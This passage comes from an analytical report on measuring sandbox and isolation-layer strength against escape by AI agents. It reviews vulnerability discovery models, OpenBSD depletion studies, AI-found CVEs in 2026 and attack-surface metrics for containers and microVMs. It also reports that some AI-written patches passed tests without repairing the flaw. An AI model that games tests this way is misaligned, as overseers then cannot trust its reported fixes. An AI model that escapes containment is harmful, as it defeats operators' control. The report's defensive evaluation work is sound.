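To test prediction, Nguyen and Massacci fitted each curve to the data up to a given month and compared its forecast with the vulnerabilities found afterwards. In a release's first year, the straight line predicted best at three, six and 12 months ahead, although at 12 months it was not clearly better than the pass mark. For releases between one and three years old, the logistic model predicted best. No model predicted adequately 24 months ahead.

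The success of the straight line is a problem for measuring strength this way, because a straight line never levels off and so gives no estimate of how many vulnerabilities remain. It predicts well because the rate of discovery usually changes little from one quarter to the next. Nguyen and Massacci also point out that most recent browser releases lasted less than a year, so few of them would get old enough for the logistic model to become the better choice. The same applies to frequently updated software that runs agents' code.

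Discovery dates are also hard to interpret for old releases. Researchers had stopped looking for flaws in Firefox 2.0 after its retirement, but its count of known vulnerabilities kept rising because some flaws they found in newer versions also affected it. The tail of its curve therefore reflects interest in its successors. Nguyen and Massacci add that the NVD may list old versions as affected when they are not, which would inflate the tail further. They tested only browsers and caution that other kinds of software may behave differently.

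A good fit can also worsen as data are added. Nguyen and Massacci report that in a 2008 comparison by Alhazmi and Malaiya, the logistic model's p-value for Windows XP was 0.147, down from 0.918 three years earlier. Rescorla's quadratic model, which failed on browsers, was the best in that comparison.

### Assumptions about discovery

In his 2007 paper *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Andy Ozment argued that most work on these models was theoretically unsound. Researchers lacked standard definitions of a vulnerability and of its discovery, so their data sets were hard to compare. They had also borrowed assumptions from reliability engineering that security data don't satisfy. Ozment objected particularly to the assumption that discoveries are independent.

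It is plausible that discoveries are independent when users stumble on bugs. But a researcher who finds a new kind of mistake will look for it elsewhere, and others who read about it will do the same, so one discovery leads to more. A run of discoveries may mean that the software has many flaws, or only that somebody has published a good way to find them, and the curve rises the same way in either case.

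The dates are doubtful too. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), an interactive explorer of CVE records, gives dates of publication, not discovery. In Malaiya's slides, 93 of the 444 Internet Explorer vulnerabilities from 1997 to 2007 have December dates, which is about a fifth where one would expect a twelfth. Windows NT and Microsoft's web server IIS have almost the same December share. Flaws are unlikely to become easier to find in December, so the pattern probably has more to do with how people report and record them. Alhazmi and Malaiya argue that reports arriving in batches should not change the long-term trend. That may be right for a decade of data, but it is little help when only a year of data is available.

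The most serious omission is effort. Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues, in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation* (2022), tried to find out how much effort matters. No public data set recorded both what testers had done and what they had found, so the researchers made one. They tested Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online store for training. In eight sessions of about five hours each, they found 43 vulnerabilities and recorded how many seconds they spent on each of two testing tools and on inspection by hand.

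The number of vulnerabilities found in each session rose and fell with the recorded time. Testers found 12 in the most productive session, with 881 seconds recorded, and three in a session with 51 seconds. The lower counts reflected less testing, but without the times they could be mistaken for a sign that the store was running out of flaws.

Sorrentino and colleagues fitted the models to seven sessions and predicted the total number of vulnerabilities found by the end of the eighth. The ordinary logistic model, with each session counted as five hours, was off by about 2.4 vulnerabilities. Its error fell to 1.3 when they used the recorded seconds instead. They also tried eight models that treat the three activities separately, the best of which was off by 0.3. Seven of the eight beat the logistic model with five-hour sessions, but only three beat it with recorded times.

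This is weak evidence for any particular formula. The best models have five or six adjustable constants, and the prediction rests on seven data points and a single later session. The timing is also partly circular. For manual inspection, the researchers timed how long it took to repeat the steps to a flaw they had already found, so sessions with more discoveries would tend to have more recorded time. The experiment is stronger evidence about what data a model needs. CVE records don't include hours worked, so nobody could apply these models to the Linux kernel or gVisor without a new source of data.

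### When versions share code

The standard models treat each release as a separate product with a fixed stock of flaws, but in practice developers keep most of the old code and add to it. Malaiya's slides suggest that if they do this steadily, new flaws replace the repaired ones, the pool stays about the same size, and the nearly straight middle phase of the curve keeps going. Four Windows releases together had about 500 vulnerabilities between July 1998 and July 2009, roughly 45 a year, with no sign of leveling off. Software like this has no fixed total number of vulnerabilities to estimate.

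Singh, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Quantifying Cross-Release Vulnerability Discovery in Software* (2025), model two releases together to account for the code they share. Each release has its own logistic curve, and another term adds the flaws found in one release because of a discovery in the other. This link weakens exponentially as the versions grow apart. They fitted the model to Windows XP and Windows Vista, and for XP it accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the running total of discovered flaws.

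The fitted constants are much less convincing. Singh and colleagues estimated that XP would eventually have about 456 vulnerabilities when they modeled it as the only release on the market, and about 5,022 when they added Vista. The NVD had recorded 834 by 2017. Singh and colleagues interpret the excess over that count as a long tail of flaws that people never found because they lost interest in XP. That is possible, but XP has long been out of use, so few people will ever look for those flaws.

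Other results suggest that the model fits the curve without capturing how the discoveries came about. The link between releases is meant to be the proportion of one version's discoveries that also turn up in the other, so it can't exceed 1, but its fitted starting values are 4.7 and 5.0. For 2012, the model attributes 65.5 XP discoveries to the influence of Vista, although the data contain only 31 XP discoveries that year. The printed data also contain a mistake, as the yearly figures for Vista add up to 217 instead of the stated 247.

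Singh and colleagues could not test the model's predictions because the estimates became too unstable to use when they held back the years after 2012. Counting the two from 2005, there are now four published totals for Windows XP, and the highest is 52 times the lowest. Changes in how vulnerabilities were counted explain only part of this difference. Singh and colleagues' data contain 152 vulnerabilities up to the end of 2004, while Alhazmi and Malaiya's contain 88 up to a few months later. Scaling up the 2005 logistic estimate by the same ratio gives about 186, still far below 834.

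### Forecasting the catalogue in 2026

Forecasting CVEs across all software should be easier than forecasting them for one product, because many of the surprises in individual products cancel out. FIRST (2026), an association of incident response teams, forecasts the total every year with a statistical model of past publication trends. Its average error for the yearly figures in 2025 was 7.48%. In February it forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. Its median forecasts for 2027 and 2028 were lower, at 51,018 and 53,289.

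Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's figure was already 69% above FIRST's median, with seven weeks left in the year.

The interval may still prove correct. To pass its upper limit, the catalogue would have to grow by more than 364 CVEs a day for the rest of the year. August came close to that pace, with about 346 a day. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives Google's figures for monthly disclosures, which rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. But the interval gives little guidance because it runs from 38% below the 2025 total to more than double it. Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, said that the difference between preparing for 30,000 vulnerabilities and for 100,000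 is strategic, and the forecast allowed for both.

FIRST's mid-year revision was smaller than it sounded. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026), who worked on the revision, compared the January to April count with a forecast of 43,757 for the year, not with the February median. That comparison produced the widely reported figure of 46% above forecast. The revised total of 65,632 was only 10% above the February median, and the catalogue passed it well before the end of the year.

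Gamblin wrote in May that software had not suddenly become less secure, and he attributed almost all of the early excess to two organizations that had greatly increased their output. SecurityBrief (2026) lists a 449% rise in GitHub's security advisories and a 3,119% rise in the activity of VulnCheck, which both assigns and counts CVE numbers. AI-assisted searching also contributed, and by November Josh Bressers of VulnCheck considered it responsible for most of the growth.

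The break was sharper still among serious flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before the release of Claude Mythos. A discovery model with fixed constants cannot predict such a change. When a new tool makes searching much easier, the speed A rises, and so does B, because people can now find flaws that would otherwise have stayed hidden. An analyst who saw a curve flatten in 2025 and concluded that few flaws were left would have been wrong, because the curve reflected only what searchers could find with the tools they had.

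### Predicting reports and estimating difficulty

Even an accurate forecast of vulnerability reports would not measure how hard it is to escape. Alhazmi and Malaiya acknowledge that their models ignore how a system is built and treat all vulnerabilities equally, so a flaw that lets an agent take over the host counts the same as one that crashes a printer driver. The models also leave out the effort needed to find a flaw or turn it into a working exploit.

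As with the kernel's CVEs, the published record omits much of the risk. Malaiya's list of sources of risk excludes vulnerabilities that people have found and patched. The data never include vulnerabilities that attackers find and keep private, and whether public discoveries leave fewer vulnerabilities for attackers to find is a separate empirical question.

Counts of flaws that attackers have used are closer to what an operator fears, but sources disagree on these too. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 (about 18 a month), up from 127 in all of 2025 (about 11 a month). VulnCheck, evidently using a different definition, estimates that a stable share of about 1.4% of CVEs are exploited, which would be about 1,400 out of 100,000.

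Defenders of the models mostly claim that they help with planning and decisions, which is a more modest claim than that they measure strength. Alhazmi and Malaiya suggest that developers could use them to decide whether a product is ready and how many people to assign to patches, and that users could use them to plan how to test and install those patches. Nguyen and Massacci envision them helping a support team prepare for the next quarter or a company decide whether to upgrade. FIRST recommends its forecasts for planning patching capacity and writing detection rules, and Leverett compares this to a city planner looking at population growth before building.

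These uses are reasonable because they depend on the number of reports, regardless of what produces them. They also require much less of the data. At month 12 in the invented example, the average wait for the next discovery is 1.7 months if the eventual total is 100 and 1.6 months if it is 200. A team that wants to know how often it will have to patch its sandbox hosts next quarter can use either curve, and a straight line would probably work as well.

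## Whether past discovery rates predict future ones: OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long made security their priority. Between 1998 and 2005, people reported flaws in its oldest code less and less often. This decline looks like evidence that the code was getting harder to break. By the same reasoning, an isolation layer that has gone years without a report of a serious flaw should be strong.

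This reasoning depends on two assumptions. One is depletion, meaning that finding and fixing flaws leaves noticeably fewer to find. The other is that people keep searching just as hard and with equally good tools. Roughly,

discoveries in a year = flaws left × the chance of finding any given one that year.

If people lose interest in a program, the chance falls and discoveries fall with it, but the flaws are still there.

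### Rescorla's argument about depletion

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), asked whether the public effort to find and fix vulnerabilities was achieving anything. Publishing a flaw does some harm, because attackers learn about it and many users are slow to install the fix. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, no harm follows unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability r. Users then suffer a period of secret attacks, at a cost of C_priv, followed by the public ones. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

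r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, so r is the share of the remaining flaws that they will find in a given period. If a program has an enormous number of flaws and people find a few each year, r is close to zero and each repair hardly matters. If the program has few flaws, r is larger, and the discovery rate should fall as repairs leave fewer flaws to find.

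He looked for such a fall in ICAT, the database that later became the NVD. He examined Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). He fitted a straight line and a decaying exponential to each, and found no significant decline in any of them. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the data, accepting biases that exaggerate depletion, he estimated that people took roughly three years to find half the flaws (the paper gives both 2.5 and 3.5). He still could not rule out that there was no depletion.

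### The OpenBSD study

Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD for *Milk or Wine* (2006) partly as a hard test of Rescorla's result. If flaws didn't run out even in a system whose developers hunted for them, they presumably wouldn't run out in ordinary systems.

The study covers 15 versions of OpenBSD, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998 and ending in November 2005. Ozment and Schechter searched old source code by hand to find when each vulnerability was introduced. Of the 140 vulnerabilities they counted, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first, so old code was not obviously worse than new code. Finding half of the 87 old flaws took at least 2.6 years. The true figure for all the flaws in version 2.3 must be higher, because this one leaves out those that nobody had found by 2005.

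People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, which adds up to one short of the total of 87. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. A standard trend test also found a decline, which became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. When Ozment and Schechter split the period into eighths, the counts were too small to show whether the decline followed a straight line or a curve.

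They also tried seven reliability models, and one passed their tests of fit and prediction. With that model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 40. The expected wait between reports had grown from about 20 days to about 42.

This is good evidence that vulnerability reports became rarer, but weaker evidence that the flaws themselves did. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that the reports don't show how many people searched, for how long or how skilled they were. They also had to count some bundles of fixes as single vulnerabilities, which may make the flaws seem to run out faster than they did.

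The estimate has also changed with more data. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) found depletion in a smaller set of OpenBSD data, but he later added a note saying that depletion starts later and proceeds more slowly than he had first calculated. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. It concluded that both became less vulnerable over time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

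### Why the two studies disagree

Ozment and Schechter attribute some of the disagreement to the ICAT database. It sometimes failed to list old versions as affected, so a flaw could look much younger than it was. But by Rescorla's analysis, this error makes depletion look stronger, so it can't easily explain why he found less of it.

For two of Rescorla's systems, the short record is a better explanation for the lack of a clear decline. His data ended in May 2003, when FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0 were about three years old. At three years, the trend test had not yet detected the OpenBSD decline either. In FreeBSD, the fitted number of discoveries per quarter fell by 0.31 each quarter, with a standard error of 0.21. That estimate is compatible with either a steady rate or a rapid decline, so Rescorla's result is better described as inconclusive than as evidence against depletion.

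The results for Windows NT and Solaris are harder to explain. Both systems had been out for about seven years and had more reported flaws than the 87 in OpenBSD's old code, yet neither showed a clear trend. OpenBSD's developers may have been better at removing flaws, or interest in the three systems may have changed in different ways. Ozment and Schechter also cite a version of Rescorla's paper in which he tested an older Red Hat release, 6.2, and found a decline, though with complicating factors.

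Data on effort might settle the matter, but little exists. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the web server Apache and 21 for Apache Tomcat. For Mozilla, the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This may be because more flaws bring in more people to repair them, or because a larger group repairs more flaws, so a drop in fixes alone doesn't show that flaws are getting scarce.

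### The honeymoon effect

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that the discovery of flaws tends to start slowly after a software release. If depletion were all that mattered, discovery would be fastest then, because the easy flaws would all still be there. The study covered 700 releases of 38 popular programs and compared the wait from release to the first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability with the wait from that vulnerability to the next. The first wait was longer in 62% of releases, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. If reports came at random at a steady rate, the first wait would be longer only half the time, and the median ratio would be 1.

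Clark and colleagues call the initial wait a honeymoon and attribute it mainly to unfamiliarity, since attackers need time to learn how a program works. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a release also affected an earlier version. People had overlooked it for at least one release, so it can't have been easy to find. The honeymoon was also relatively longer when the first flaw was in new code than when it was in inherited code, which attackers had had more time to study.

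The effect is less robust than this suggests. In 2001 and 2004, only 50% and 49% of releases had a honeymoon, about what chance would produce. About a fifth of the first flaws were already public before the release came out, and when Clark and colleagues allowed for those, the median ratio fell to 1.0. The published medians also look inconsistent. The overall median is 1.54, but it should normally lie between the medians for open-source releases (1.23) and closed-source releases (1.48).

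Still, increased attention can outweigh the depletion of vulnerabilities for years. Clark and colleagues report that people found 28 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in its first year and 119 in a single year about six years after its release. Across all the releases they studied, the median time from release to the first reported vulnerability was 110 days, so a few months without one after a new sandbox launches are weak evidence that it is strong.

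### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers can also estimate Rescorla's r directly by checking how often someone else finds a flaw that one person already knows about. His pooled data give an estimate of about 22% a year, which he thought was probably too high.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied this for the research organization RAND, using rare access to a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits for vulnerabilities that had no public fix when the group found them. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software makers' records to count how often different people reported the same serious flaw.

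| Source | Flaws | Found by somebody else | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection | 0.9% | 90 days |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection | 5.8% | One year |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection | 40% | 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 10.8% | Until the public fix |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% | Until the public fix |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 21.9% | Until the public fix |
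| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL, an encryption library | 2 of 57 | Until the public fix |

The rates differ mainly because the studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that a skilled private group was keeping secret. They suggest that such groups look for different kinds of flaws, and use different methods, than people who report what they find. Herr and colleagues counted any flaw that two parties found independently, even if one of them was Google's own automated testing system. People who report flaws in the same browser may well use similar tools, which would make them more likely to find the same flaws.

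Both data sets have weaknesses. Herr and colleagues had to lower their first estimates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, partly because some of the duplicates in Chrome's database came from a single automated system. Their method also misses some duplicates, because people have little reason to report a flaw after the fix is public. The RAND data are secret and have reliable dates for only about 127 exploits. The rate of loss in those data also depends on how it is calculated. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than a year and a half, a much faster loss than 5.8% a year.

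The assumption that flaws are found in random order is doubtful too. The OpenSSL flaw known as Heartbleed went unnoticed for three years, and then two groups found it within days of each other. Something probably led both groups to look in the same place, although it may have been a coincidence.

Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rate of rediscovery could mean there are so many flaws that people seldom find the same one, or that flaws are very hard to find. The first explanation would worry someone buying an isolation layer, while the second would reassure them. A high rate is also ambiguous, because it describes flaws that somebody has already found, which are probably easier to find than the rest.

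### AI search in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues described Anthropic's new model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the company claimed that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. It also claimed a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg.

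A flaw of that age would have entered OpenBSD in about 1999, roughly a year after the first version that Ozment and Schechter studied, so it was in the code for most of their study and for another two decades. This is consistent with their finding, because their model estimated that about a third of even the oldest flaws were still undiscovered, and slow depletion allows some to last for decades. But the falling discovery rate also reflected the limits of the search.

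Even when flaws are really being depleted, a falling discovery rate can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws, each with a 50% chance of discovery in a year, and 80 hard ones, each with a 0.5% chance. Developers fix every flaw that people find and add no new ones. After eight years, a new tool raises each hard flaw's chance of discovery to 30% a year.

| Year | Flaws found | Flaws left at the end of the year |
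|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 89.6 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 84.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 79.7 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 76.9 |
| 9 (new tool) | 23.1 | 53.8 |

By year eight, more than three-quarters of the original flaws remain, but discoveries have fallen by about 95%, so a fitted curve would suggest that hardly any are left. Discoveries fall because the easy flaws run out and the search can never find most of the hard ones. People search just as hard throughout, so even a perfect record of hours worked would not reveal the problem.

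Data from 2026 fit this picture but don't prove it. The surge in kernel CVEs came as AI reports improved, and ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) describes the same improvement across open-source projects. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. If earlier searchers had removed the worst flaws, the remaining ones should be milder. However, people may be using AI tools on the most exposed code, which could also explain Google's finding.

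Raw totals of reported flaws still need checking, as Kroah-Hartman's review of Mythos's kernel reports showed. But even if the total shrinks, one confirmed flaw that survived for 27 years is enough to show that a long discovery record can be incomplete.

An AI search that finds no flaws in a program doesn't show that none remain. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) gives an example from curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data. On 24 August, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos could find no more flaws in it and that OpenAI's security tool showed an empty list. The security company AISLE then ran its own AI system on curl, and by the next day it had produced 29 reports, six of which led to CVEs. Fort was writing for AISLE and had a commercial reason to publicize the result, but Stenberg's posts are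 public and dated.

### Whether the fixes make code harder to break

However, the rise in discoveries could be a sign of improvement. If AI tools find old flaws and developers fix them, the code should end up stronger than before. In the invented example, five years of searching with the new tool would leave about 13 of the initial 77 flaws, so an attacker with the same tool would have much less to find.

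This is partly why Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos before the public. The program, Project Glasswing, began with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). There is also some evidence of depletion in curl. In May, Stenberg reported a vulnerability that Mythos had found, and by late August Mythos was finding none. Curl was probably harder to break by then for an attacker who relied on Mythos, although AISLE's system could still find flaws.

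However, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, said in October that reports to curl were not slowing down. He also described duplicate reports from people running the same tools. These could appear because the tools are running out of new flaws to find, or because they all find the same easy flaws first. Many of the reports concern ordinary bugs, so their number doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remain.

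Fixes can also fail. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complex vulnerabilities. Few of the patches blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Some covered only part of the faulty code, and others passed the tests without repairing the underlying mistake. A count of AI-written fixes can therefore overstate how many flaws are gone, though the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary patches, because the six cases were deliberately difficult and newer models may do better.

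The benefit also depends on how quickly fixes reach users and how many new flaws developers add. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle to keep up with AI-found bugs. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities in the original study entered the code after version 2.3. If a project adds code faster than its developers can check it, the project could fix thousands of flaws without becoming any stronger.

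A direct test would have the same AI system attack a version from before the surge and a fully patched version from after it, with the same budget for each. If breaking the newer version took more attempts or more money, the fixes would have made it stronger against that attacker. The totals published in 2026 count flaws and fixes but don't include this comparison.

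## Attack-surface size: from FTP servers to containers and microVMs

CVE counts, fitted curves and discovery rates all depend on how hard people have searched for flaws. Attack-surface metrics avoid this problem because they don't use discoveries. A system's attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can send data into it or get data out, and an analyst can count these even in a product nobody has attacked. For isolation layers, the usual metrics are the number of system calls that reach the host and the number of lines of host code behind them.

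### Howard's score for Windows

In 2003 Michael Howard of Microsoft published a score for comparing versions of Windows. He listed 17 features that attackers often used, such as open network sockets and guest accounts, gave each a weight, and added up the weights of every instance on a running machine. Howard, Pincus and Wing added three more features and spelled out the formula in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. An open socket adds 1.0 to the score. A named pipe, another channel between programs, adds only 0.8 because attackers generally can't reach it over the internet. A service adds 0.4, plus another 0.8 if it runs by default and another 0.9 if it runs as administrator.

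Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server, IIS, scored 598.3. Windows 2000, which came with IIS switched on, scored 342.2. Following Microsoft's security checklists, which disable services and remove accounts, reduced the scores to 395.4 and 305.1. Howard and colleagues took these reductions as a sign that the score works, because machines set up this way had escaped the Code Red worm.

The same figures contain a counterexample. Code Red infected Windows 2000 with its default settings but not locked-down NT 4.0, even though NT 4.0 still had the higher score. Infection presumably depended on whether a machine exposed the component that the worm attacked, which a total score doesn't measure.

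Howard and colleagues were cautious about the total score because it adds up things with different units. A machine with many open sockets and no weak accounts could get the same score as one with many weak accounts and no open sockets. They preferred to compare one feature at a time, and only between configurations of similar systems. They wrote that using the score to compare Windows with Linux would be "a big mistake".

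### Methods, channels and data

Howard's approach needs an expert to choose the features and weights. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (2011), Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing report that when they tried it on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to set the weights and ended up treating every feature equally. They wanted a definition that would apply to any program.

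Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, divide the surface into methods, channels and data items. The methods are the program's functions that receive data from outside or send data out. The channels are its open connections, such as network sockets. The data items are files and other stored data that the program reads or writes and an attacker might also be able to use. Each item contributes

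damage potential ÷ effort.

A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. Effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs to use the method. The measurement adds up the contributions for each kind of item separately, giving three numbers.

"Effort" here covers only the work of getting an account on the system, not the work of finding a flaw or writing an exploit. An agent in a sandbox starts with whatever access the operator gave it, so this kind of effort would be a poor measure of how hard the sandbox is to escape.

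Manadhata and colleagues applied the metric to two programs that serve files over the internet, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. Each has somewhat under 30,000 lines of code. For privilege, they assigned 5 to root (full control of the machine), 4 to a special account that ProFTPD uses, and 3 to an ordinary user. For access, they assigned 5 to root, 3 to a user who has logged in, and 1 to anyone else. A method that runs as root and needs no login therefore contributes 5 ÷ 1 = 5.

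| Method runs as | Attacker needs | Each adds | ProFTPD methods | ProFTPD total | Wu-FTPD methods | Wu-FTPD total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Root access | 1.00 | 16 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Root | Login | 1.67 | 25 | 41.7 | 11 | 18.3 |
| Root | No login | 5.00 | 27 | 135.0 | 39 | 195.0 |
| Special account | Login | 1.33 | 10 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Special account | No login | 4.00 | 29 | 116.0 | 0 | 0 |
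| Ordinary user | Login | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary user | Guest or anonymous access | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 165.0 |
| Sum | | | 107 | 322.0 | 119 | 392.3 |

The paper gives 312.99 for ProFTPD's methods, but its own counts and weights add up to 322. With either figure, ProFTPD does better than Wu-FTPD on methods, where lower is better. The servers tie on channels, since each opens one, which contributes 1.00. Wu-FTPD does slightly better on data, with 17.60 against ProFTPD's 18.90. The metric doesn't rank the servers overall, so an administrator has to decide which of the three matters most.

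The result for methods also depends on the weights. Manadhata and colleagues varied the gap between neighboring privilege levels, and between neighboring access levels, from 1 to 20. With a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, ProFTPD scores 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With a privilege gap of 17 and an access gap of 6, the order reverses, and ProFTPD scores 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1. They recommend a medium gap for privilege and a medium or high one for access, so that both sets of weights influence the result. That is sensible, but it doesn't show which weights match what attackers do.

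They also measured two email servers. Courier had 229 methods on its attack surface and Cyrus had 147, so Courier scored worse under almost any choice of weights. The weighted metric was most reliable where counting methods would have given the same ranking.

### Evidence for and against the metric

Manadhata and Wing use attack-surface size only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one product or two FTP servers, and leave other uses for later research. They claim that if a program has a large attack surface, an attacker will probably find it easier to exploit the program's existing vulnerabilities, and will do more damage. They say a large attack surface doesn't mean that the program has many vulnerabilities.

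Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 expert system administrators and statistically analyzed two years of Microsoft's security bulletins, which they describe as validating the steps of their method. This supports the choice of these ingredients, but a direct test of the metric would measure whether attackers need more effort to break into the server with the lower score. CVE counts couldn't replace such a test because they depend on how much effort people put into looking for vulnerabilities.

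Crash reports provide some independent evidence that exposed code matters. When a program crashes, the system often records a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running. In *Reusing Stack Traces*, Theisen treats any code that appears in such a trace as part of the attack surface. In a sample of 10 million traces from Windows 8, 48.4% of the system's binaries (compiled program files) appeared. These included 94.8% of the binaries in which developers had fixed a vulnerability. A binary that appeared in a trace was therefore about 19 times as likely to have had a vulnerability fixed as one that didn't.

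In Firefox, 8.4% of source files appeared in a trace, and these probably included 72.1% of all the files with fixed vulnerabilities. Theisen's wording implies instead that 72.1% of the files in traces had a fixed vulnerability, but the first reading fits the Windows result better.

These results support looking first at code that outside data can reach, but they are less helpful for judging strength. Code that runs often is likely both to crash more and to attract more researchers, so some of the association may come from use rather than exposure. Theisen also reports a model for predicting which Windows binaries were vulnerable. Of the binaries it flagged, 69% were vulnerable, but it found only 4% of all the vulnerable ones.

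In *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, Heumann, Keller and Türpe explain why a system with a smaller attack surface might not be more secure in practice. If two systems are otherwise equal and face the same attackers, the one with the smaller surface should be less vulnerable on average. But real systems also differ in code quality, where their defects are, their defenses and how people use them. Any of these can outweigh the difference in size, so a large program written by a careful team may be harder to break into than a small one written carelessly.

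Their own metric for websites has 22 components, including the use of cookies, file uploads and scripts from other sites, but it doesn't measure how well developers wrote the code behind those features. Two collaboration products, BSCW and cFolders, both scored 16.98, with identical values for every component, although the quality of their code could differ greatly.

### Shrinking the kernel

Isolation layers seem better suited to this kind of measurement than FTP servers because many of them expose the same software, the Linux kernel. If two layers run on the same kernel version, the kernel's code quality is the same for both, but they differ in how much of that code an agent can reach.

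Linux distributors include many features to suit as many users as possible, so far more kernel code is available by default than any one machine needs. Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues developed an automated way to build a kernel with only the features needed for a particular workload and set of hardware, and a framework for measuring the attack surface of the resulting kernels (*Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, 2013). They found that tailoring reduced the attack surface by at least about half for realistic server workloads.

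This approach removes code more thoroughly than a system call filter. Different system calls share much of the same kernel code, so blocking one call may leave most of the code behind it reachable through others. Code that isn't in the kernel can't be reached through any call. But somebody has to know what the workload needs, which is easier for a web server than for an agent, which may install a new tool halfway through a task.

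### The horizontal attack profile

In 2018 James Bottomley, a kernel developer at IBM, tried to turn the amount of reachable code into a measure of security. He distinguished two risks. The vertical attack profile covers all the code that serves one customer, from the application down to the hardware. The horizontal attack profile, which is the one that matters for containing an agent, covers the shared code through which one customer could attack the host or its other customers. According to LWN's report of one of his talks, Bottomley thinks cloud providers like virtual machines partly because they make customers responsible for more of the vertical profile.

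His method appears in Hansen Partnership's *Measuring the Horizontal Attack Profile of Nabla Containers*, a post on his own site. The formula is

horizontal attack profile = bugs per line × lines of host kernel code reached.

Bottomley assumed that bugs are spread evenly through the kernel, so the first factor is the same for every layer and only the amount of code matters. He ran ordinary workloads, including a database and two web servers. After each system had settled down, he used a kernel tool to record which functions ran. If any part of a function ran, he counted all its lines.

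Bottomley compared Docker, gVisor, Kata Containers and Nabla. Kata runs each container in a virtual machine. Nabla, an IBM project, combines each application with a small operating system, so the application makes very few requests to the host. Nabla reached the least host code, and he called it twice as secure as the virtual machine. Docker was only slightly worse than Kata. gVisor was about level with Docker on most workloads and significantly worse on one, which he attributed to the many system calls made by Go, the language gVisor is written in.

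This ranking would surprise most people who choose gVisor because they think Docker is too weak. It also rests on a questionable step, because Bottomley measured well-behaved programs. He acknowledged that a malicious program could greatly increase Docker's figure by making system calls that the application normally doesn't use, but answered that an operator can block those calls with a tight filter.

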